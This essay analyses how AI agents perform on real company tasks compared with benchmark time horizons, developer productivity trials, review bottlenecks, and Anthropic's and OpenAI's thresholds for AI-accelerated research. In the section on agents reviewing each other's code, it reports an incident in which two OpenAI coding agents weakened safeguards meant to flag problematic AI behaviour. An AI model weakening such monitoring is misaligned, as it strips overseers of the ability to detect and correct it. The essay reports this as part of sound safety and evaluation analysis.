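Finding a way around a bottleneck can also take as long as going through it. Regulators need evidence that a laboratory test predicts what happens in living bodies before they accept it in place of an animal experiment, and the first such evidence has to come from the slow experiments the test is meant to replace.

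## Task length and speed in actual use

Benchmark designers choose each task, write full instructions and let the agent work alone. In a company, people give the agent whatever job has come up, omit some of the background, and step in when it makes a mistake. OpenAI and Google have both measured how their agents perform in company use. At an 80% success rate, their agents finish tasks that would take a person minutes, compared with hours on METR's tests.

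### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's first report on its own research staff, from September 2026, gives success rates for the tasks that researchers gave to coding agents from January to July. OpenAI had an AI classifier look for evidence of how each task turned out. It grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

OpenAI's time estimates may be as rough as the experts' estimates for METR's tasks. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably raises the success rates, because outcomes are easier to judge on tasks with clear goals, and agents do better on those tasks.

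In the six months before the report, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the 4- to 8-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

OpenAI's second report, published on 18 November, used an updated method and gave the share of tasks that agents finished without intervention. The table combines figures from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

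| Delegated work | Period | Finished without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 human hours | March | 23% |
| | October | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 human hours | March | 13% |
| | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents fail 75% of tasks involving inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen got this figure by subtracting the 25% of tasks that agents finished without help from 100%. This overstates the failure rate, because the 75% includes tasks that an agent finished after a person corrected it or answered a question.

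The improvement since March is hard to interpret because the overall success rate also depends on the mix of monitoring and coding tasks that researchers delegate. Suppose agents always complete 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring makes up a tenth of the delegated tasks, the overall success rate is 30%. If it grows to four-tenths, the rate rises to 47%, even though the agents have not improved.

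OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Its September report supports this possibility, as monitoring and technical help were the kinds of work that grew most noticeably between January and August. Better models probably explain part of the rise from 23% to 46%, but the figures don't show how much.

OpenAI also has some evidence that doesn't depend on a classifier. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of its main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI found no sign that they were asking people elsewhere. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Agents were apparently solving problems that researchers used to take to colleagues, though these changes don't show how long the problems would have taken a person.

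### Whether OpenAI has its research intern

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected to OpenAI's claim to have reached this goal, because the company had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and published the result itself. It also objected that most of the evidence was about spending. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day at public prices, which shows that researchers find agents worth using but not that agents can do an intern's job.

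The definition requires that the tasks are well-defined, that people direct the work, and that some of the tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. The first two parts are easy to accept. Researchers were clearly giving agents a lot of work, and the frequent interventions don't count against the claim, because an intern also gets direction.

The third part has much less support. The longest tasks with results in OpenAI's September text take 4 to 8 hours, or at most one working day. METR's formula gives a rough estimate for longer tasks. If the typical task in each band is near the middle (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), the October success rates of 46% and 35% imply that agents would finish about 17% of three-day tasks without help. They would finish more with help.

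By its own definition, OpenAI can say that it has an intern, because "can carry out" sets no success rate and a few successes would be enough. An employer would expect a human intern to finish more than one in six three-day assignments without being rescued, although an agent's failures cost less and a supervisor can give the same assignment to several agents.

### How much the agents run

OpenAI's reports also include running time, which is easy to mistake for the amount of work done. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every workday of human labour. Until June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. According to The Rundown AI, the November report gives an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day.

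eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly says that the figure of 3.1 shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The November figure makes the point even more clearly. It comes to about 46 hours of running time a day for each researcher. If agents spent all of it on successful work at three times human speed, each researcher would get 17 days' worth of human work done every day. OpenAI does not claim anything close to this. Much of the running time presumably goes on failed attempts, waiting for experiments, and jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do.

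A high total can come from many short runs. More than two-thirds of researchers had, on average, at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of the day. Six agents working through an eight-hour day would total slightly more than the average, even if no run lasted longer than ten minutes.

Agent use has also grown quickly outside research. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that, between November 2025 and June 2026, the median user's output of text from AI tools grew 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. The average lawyer or recruiter at the company now generates more than 85% of that text with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These figures, too, measure activity, and a lawyer whose agent writes 13 times as much text may not complete 13 times as much work.

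### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used the companies' figures to argue that benchmark horizons are badly misleading about real work. Naam compared the internal 80% horizons for OpenAI and Google with horizons based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Naam converted each model's ECI score into the horizon that METR would be expected to find.

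| Benchmark-based estimate of the 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI conversion for the company's own model | 33 times | 41 times |
| The original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| ECI conversion for the best models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the ratios in the last row gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Google's data come from its documentation for the model Gemini 4 Argon. Google concludes in the model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), that some parts of AI research are being automated but that people remain involved.

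OpenAI's published success rates support Naam's figure for the company. The curve through the October rates of 46% and 35% reaches 80% at about 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12. That is about as close as one could expect when extrapolating to tasks about a tenth as long as those in the shorter band.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Fitting the same curve to the March and October figures suggests that this depends heavily on the success rate used.

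| Horizon for work without intervention | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon of OpenAI's agents grew not much more slowly than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months implies, but their 80% horizon hardly grew. The agents became much better at tasks they used to fail, but they still failed short tasks often enough to keep the 80% horizon low. The 50% horizon matters more for work that is easy to check and rerun, and the 80% horizon matters more for work that nobody will check.

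### The replies to Naam

Naam lists three objections from critics, one of which is that the ECI may be the wrong measure. The conversion does seem to produce high figures. It puts the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours on 1 September. Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours in November, but that was a 50% horizon, equivalent to only about 5 hours at 80% if the curve is as steep as GPT-5's.

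Using METR's own result of five hours instead of the ECI conversion narrows the gap, but five hours is still about 18 times the 16 minutes implied by OpenAI's success rates.

A second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case those two companies' internal data would be weak evidence about the best AI. This could partly explain the largest ratios, which compare both companies with the best models from any developer. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because these compare each company's internal results with an estimate for its own model.

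Anthropic has published a figure for how much of its own work Claude takes on, while OpenAI measures how often delegated tasks succeed without help. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic's figure gives longer tasks more weight and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. A company could score well on one of these measures and badly on the other, so the two figures can't show which company's agents are better. Naam wants Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's.

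The third objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to make an unworkable idea work. METR removes broken tasks from its tests, but everyday work still includes them.

Impossible tasks could distort an 80% horizon just as a few broken ones would distort METR's 99% horizons. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no agent could score above 80%. OpenAI's October figures would then mean that agents finished 57.5% of the possible 2- to 4-hour tasks and about 44% of the possible 4- to 8-hour ones, and the 80% horizon for possible tasks would be about 44 minutes instead of 16. A share this large seems unlikely for tasks such as monitoring, where agents succeeded 79% of the time across all lengths, but it may be plausible for more experimental work.

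### What else could produce the gap

METR's tasks and OpenAI's differ in other ways that make the internal horizons shorter.

The first is the choice of tasks. Unlike METR's self-contained tasks, the jobs that researchers delegate come from the middle of a project, where the goal may be vague and the result may depend on someone else's unfinished code. Researchers might also give agents the easiest jobs and keep the hard ones for themselves, which would make the internal horizons longer. OpenAI's researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks, so the effect of this selection may be shrinking.

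The comparison also depends on how well people know the work, because METR times newcomers. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, and those researchers need only a third of a newcomer's time, METR's 5-hour horizon at 80% would correspond to 1 hour 40 minutes. That is 2.3 times the 44 minutes from the previous calculation, so two plausible corrections could reduce the gap from 18 times to a little more than two. Neither correction has been measured, and both could be much smaller.

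Quality standards can differ too. A researcher may reject code that would pass a benchmark's tests, and OpenAI's staff complained about "AI slop" in interviews. Whether OpenAI's classifier would count such code as a failure depends on what the researcher did with it.

Finally, OpenAI's November figures count a task as unsuccessful if a person intervened in any way. A task the agent completed would count as unsuccessful if someone told it where a file was, even if they would have told a colleague the same thing. Amodei's definition of powerful AI is more lenient because it allows the system to ask for clarification.

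If more than half of the successful 4- to 8-hour tasks in October had involved an intervention, as in the September report, the total success rate would have been above 70%, since agents finished 35% of the tasks alone. A model with METR's 27-hour horizon and GPT-5's slope would complete about 78% of tasks in the middle of that band. The total was probably lower than 70%, because agents usually need less help as they improve. Some of the assisted tasks would also have failed without help, so the fair comparison with METR is somewhere between the unassisted rate and the total.

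This calculation also shows that ratios between horizons can exaggerate differences in performance. Because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, tasks must be much shorter to raise an agent's success rate from 35% to 80%. One agent's horizon can therefore be eighteen times shorter than another's when their success rates on the same tasks are 35% and 78%. The success rates are more useful to a manager deciding whether to delegate an afternoon's work.

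Naam is right that a 27-hour benchmark horizon doesn't guarantee that agents can complete 27-hour jobs in a company. But the 80% figures alone don't show that the benchmark trend is wrong. They reflect impossible requests and a strict rule about help as well as the agents' limits, and OpenAI's 50% horizon rose quickly over the same months.

### Whether people finish sooner with AI

Success rates don't show whether people finish sooner with an agent than without one. The best-known test of this is METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

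The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. At that rate, a job that takes two hours without AI would take about 143 minutes with it, and they would believe it had taken 96. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent a lot of time reading, testing and discarding code.

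The trial was small, the tools are now very old, and people who know a project well have the least to gain from help with it. The finding about perception is less dated. People who write less code can feel that they are working faster, even if they spend the time reviewing code instead. Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them may have the same problem.

METR ran a larger study with newer tools and described the early results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Both margins of error included zero. METR thought the true time savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand.

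For example, suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for five of ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other five, saving 25% of the total time. If the developer leaves the first five out of the study to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand, the researchers will measure no saving.

Agents also make tasks harder to time. A developer who starts three agents and then answers email has no obvious way to record how long each task took.

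METR has since tried a design that avoids both problems. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud gave every participant the same task, to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. They randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants never had to work without AI and couldn't hold back a task. Bravansky and Mahamud counted only active working time, up to eight hours.

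People with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This compares two models, so the speed-up over working without AI could be larger. The pilot had only one task, which suits agents well because a program's running time is easy to measure and agents can try many changes. The hours exclude time when participants were only waiting. That makes sense if they have other work to do, but it means the result may not have arrived 1.8 times sooner.

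For the November report, OpenAI asked 101 of its staff how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40%. If output is proportional to headcount, a team that produces as much with 60% of its staff must get about 1.7 times as much from each person. That is close to the figure from METR's pilot, but the agreement means little because the respondents didn't have to dismiss anyone, and the 2025 trial gives reason to distrust such judgements.

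### How review becomes the limit

When people do finish their own part sooner, the rest of the organisation may not keep up. Two studies from 2026 followed developers' output beyond the writing of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al.) studied 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to a program) per developer did double, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise.

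That is a good result for the company, though a team can also meet this kind of target by splitting the same work into smaller changes. If the share of mistakes stays constant, doubling the number of changes also doubles the number of mistakes. A team that reverses 3 of every 100 changes has to find and repair 6 when it makes 200.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 article about their study. Downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 times the coding for 1.3 times the releases).

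Limited review time can produce this pattern. Suppose a team writes 100 changes a week and can review 120. If agents double the number written to 200, the team can still release only 120, an increase of 20%, and the review queue grows by 80 a week. After five weeks, 400 changes are waiting, which would take more than three weeks to review. Faster agents would lengthen the queue without increasing the number of changes released.

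The real team has several options, each with a drawback. It could spend less time on each review and miss more mistakes. It could move people from writing to reviewing, which helps only until everybody is reviewing. It could also stop asking for changes it doesn't need, which may be the best solution if downloads haven't risen.

The Demirer result has possible explanations besides review time. A release may also have to wait for a decision about what users want, a test with customers or a fixed date. Some of the extra coding may have gone into experiments that developers never meant to release.

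Agents can also review each other's work. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a team that has done this for almost all of its code. An agent checks its own changes, asks other agents to review them, responds to their comments and repeats this until all the reviewing agents approve. People may review the changes but don't have to.

This removes the queue, and it works best where tests can catch what the reviewers miss. Where tests can't do this, the team depends on the reviewing agents to notice mistakes made by an agent like them. Srinivasan and colleagues found that reviews by other agents did not reliably make teams' work safer. In an incident report of 20 October, described by EconoTimes, OpenAI said that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

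Checking can also lag behind in mathematics. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a collection of AI-written mathematical results on 6 October, many with formal versions that a computer can check. The next day, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, and more corrections followed later in the month. The errors came to light quickly because other people could examine the arguments. Inside a company, the only person available to examine a flawed experiment may be an overworked researcher with five other agents waiting for an answer.

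## Research pace as a test of speed claims

Reviews, failed attempts and waits for experiments can use up much of the time that agents save. If agents speed up research anyway, a company's models should improve faster than before. Anthropic and OpenAI have both set safety thresholds that apply once research reaches a certain pace, regardless of the length of task a single agent can complete.

A threshold based on research pace counts only time savings that speed up the research process as a whole. But a company can measure its pace only after the progress has happened, and progress may speed up for reasons unrelated to AI.

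### Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the company's rules for managing the risks of its own models. One of its thresholds is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sums up the two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to AI research.
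2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In February 2026, the policy described this as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean doubling either the pace of progress in capabilities or the productivity of researchers. According to Anthropic's record of changes (2026), the April version clarified that it meant capabilities. That condition is harder to meet, because researchers can become several times as productive without doubling the pace of progress. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, was still the latest in early November.

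OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI that improves AI. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024. The "Critical" threshold is fully automated AI research, shown by either an early or a late sign. The early sign is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The late sign is a model "causing a generational model improvement", such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and doing so "sustainably for several months".

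That wording dates from April 2025 and appears to be the latest. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a new version was coming, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework in September.

OpenAI's threshold is much higher than Anthropic's. OpenAI's framework gives four weeks as an example of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, so the same progress would have taken about 20 weeks then. At Anthropic's threshold of double the earlier pace, it would take ten weeks. OpenAI's lagging indicator also takes months to confirm, and three months at five times the 2024 pace would bring 15 months' worth of progress.

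*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the threshold is too permissive and that nobody could measure it. OpenAI's framework doesn't define a "generational" improvement or "several months". At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development, but only until it has specified adequate safeguards. The post proposes halting development when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as evaluated by an independent body. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, that would happen around the end of 2027. This rule is easier to state, but somebody would have to build and time a large set of tasks that take people months. It could also miss a company that sped up its research with huge numbers of shorter tasks.

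### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on research pace comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for the work for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

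According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Naam used. METR compared the growth of AECI scores since October 2025 with their growth from March 2024 to October 2025. The table gives the estimates that Bot Mutiny reports.

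| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make later growth look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

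The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could support a different account, in which capabilities jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise advanced at the old rate. That account no longer fits when the internal models are included. Outsiders can't test those models, so they have to rely on Anthropic's scores.

The measured speedup also depends on the earlier period used for comparison. METR uses March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's threshold uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Suppose the index rose 10 points a year in METR's earlier period and now rises 19, a ratio of 1.9. If it once sustained 12 points a year without much help from AI, the ratio for Anthropic's threshold would be only about 1.6. But if AI was already helping in METR's earlier period, the pace without it would have been below 10 points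 a year, and the ratio for Anthropic's threshold could be above 1.9.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably had a larger role in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. Whether that meets the threshold depends on how strictly one reads "plausibly due to AI".

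People were still involved in this research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without them, although researchers described "signs of life".

Readers can't check most of the reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions, which the company said were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Publishing it might not settle the matter, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

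### Progress observed and progress expected

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

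An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public statement was accurate about the central estimate, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company might be to its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

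In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

On 10 November, in an amended S-1, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, and it makes sense for an early warning, because a company that waited for a clear doubling would react late. But Anthropic has therefore not said that AI already makes its research move twice as fast. Its forecasts are also harder for outsiders to check than its past results, and they were among the things it redacted.

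### From a doubled pace to researchers ten times as productive

Cotra argues that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers much more, perhaps tenfold. The calculation has three steps, each with its own assumption.

A model's capabilities depend on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently its algorithms use that power. METR found that training compute had not grown faster than before, so faster algorithmic progress must account for the whole increase in pace. If computing power supplied a share *c* of earlier progress, algorithmic progress must be (2 − *c*) / (1 − *c*) times as fast to double the overall pace. That is 2.5 times if *c* is a third and 3 times if it is a half. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

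**Experiments need computing power as well as people.** Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas formula, which economists often use to combine two inputs:

pace of algorithmic progress = *L*^*a* × *E*^(1−*a*)

Here *L* is research labour, *E* is the computing power for experiments, and *a* is the weight of labour. Cotra gives the two inputs equal weight, so *a* is a half. If *E* does not change, making progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires 2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times as much labour.

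**Ideas get harder to find.** Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so each new one takes more work. Before AI helped much, hiring and growth in computing power made up for this. Hiring has not sped up to match the faster progress. AI has to make up the difference, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10.

The second step affects the answer most. The table gives the labour increase needed before the third step, for different weights.

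| Weight of labour | Algorithms improve 2× as fast | 2.5× as fast | 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 8× | 16× | 27× |
| One half (Cotra) | 4× | 6.3× | 9× |
| Two thirds | 2.8× | 4× | 5.2× |
| Four fifths | 2.4× | 3.1× | 3.9× |

In the middle case, researchers need to be about four times as productive if labour counts for two thirds, and 16 times as productive if it counts for one third.

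For the third step, suppose that research inputs must grow by 50% a year just to keep algorithmic progress steady. After six months at 2.5 times the old pace, a company has made 15 months' worth of progress, nine months more than usual. With equal weights, the labour increase needed to sustain that pace would rise from 6.3 times to about 11 times after those six months, and to about 21 times after a year. The labour increase implied by a given pace therefore depends heavily on how long that pace has lasted.

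In a July note, Thomas Kwa gave a much lower figure, guessing that AI would double overall research progress when researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. This doubling excludes growth in computing power, so it seems closest to Cotra's case of algorithms improving twice as fast, which needs a fourfold increase. Most of the gap between 3.5 and 10 would then come from Cotra's first and third steps. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the model.

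The formula could also be wrong to assume that enough extra labour can always make up for scarce computing power. If the two combine like the parts of a job in Amdahl's law, with equal weights, even unlimited labour could only double the rate of algorithmic progress while experiments stayed the same. In that case, no increase in researchers' productivity would produce the rates in Cotra's calculation.

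Cotra compares a tenfold increase in research pace to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate. The tenfold figure resembles the lower end of Amodei's "10x-100x human speed", but it describes people working with AI. Models that write 100 times as fast as a person might speed up researchers only tenfold, and several slower copies working together might achieve the same gain.

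### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic's staff say informally that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the estimate of 10. The agreement is weak support because Cotra's method would have given 4 or 16 with other reasonable weights for labour, and neither would have seemed far from 12.

People are also poor judges of such figures. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who felt faster with AI were actually slower. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) warns that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. METR (2026) also criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, wording and coarse answer choices, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. An informal report is unlikely to be more careful than that earlier survey.

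Staff may not all mean the same thing by "12 times". A researcher who does half of the old work 12 times as fast, and the other half at the old speed, is about 1.8 times as fast overall. Agents can also do work that nobody would have done before. Kwa suggests AI may speed people up more than 20-fold on low-stakes code worth only 5 to 20% as much as normal code.

### Choosing which experiments to run

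If computing power for experiments is scarce, a company can also speed up by running better experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight new, open-ended problems typical of AI research. The model being tested designed an experiment, a fixed coding agent ran it, and the model used the result to plan the next one. This separated the choice of experiments from coding skill. Each run ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of clock time.

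Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each problem. A researcher who matched the expert's score with half the computing power would count as twice as good. Claude Opus 5.5 was rated 2.3 times as good, so it could reach a score in 10 hours of computing that took the expert 23. The confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead over the experts could be small. It also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert.

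A gain like this would change Cotra's calculation. If AI chose experiments well enough to make each hour of them worth 2.3 hours, researchers would need to be 2.7 times as productive in other respects, instead of 6.3 times, to improve algorithms 2.5 times as fast. This assumes that Anthropic's researchers choose experiments about as well as Sherburn's experts and would let the AI choose for them.

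Sherburn found that the efficiency of the best models had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores kept doubling every 14.6 months. The two results are compatible because scores often rise slowly late in a run, so a slightly better model can reach the expert's score much sooner. If an expert scores 70 after 20 hours and 72 after 40, a model that scores 72 after 20 hours is twice as efficient but only two points ahead at that point. Models are therefore improving faster than before in how efficiently they match good research, but there is no sign yet that they are going beyond it at a faster rate.

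TasteVal also gives the model the problem to work on. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those published by a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing.

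In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models picked broad directions similar to the researchers' but fell far behind on specific approaches. This test penalises good ideas that no human published, so it is weaker evidence than a test of whether the ideas work.

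### Whether bottlenecks will hold the pace down

Choosing research directions is one likely bottleneck. If AI makes experiments much easier to run but people still decide which questions to pursue, a company may answer many more questions without asking better ones. Kwa notes that work other than coding can also slow research. Computing power also limits experiments, and easy ideas become scarcer as progress speeds up.

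The main counterargument is that METR looked for such limits and did not find them. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that it saw no strong diminishing returns, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks. Some forecasters had also expected limits to appear sooner. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of the year.

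Cotra and Mowshowitz both note that a simple extrapolation implies even faster progress, because better models would speed up the research that produces the next ones. Superintelligence or full automation could then be less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes that each gain in capability speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. One year of acceleration, measured mostly on tasks with clear answers, is too little evidence to establish that.

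A doubled pace is also compatible with a large bottleneck that has not yet had much effect. If training runs, experiments and decisions that AI cannot shorten used to take up half the time needed for a year's progress, the pace could approach twice its old level but never exceed it. METR's central estimate is at that limit. A sustained pace of three times the old one would mean that these fixed delays had taken up no more than a third of the time, and OpenAI's threshold of five times would mean no more than a fifth.
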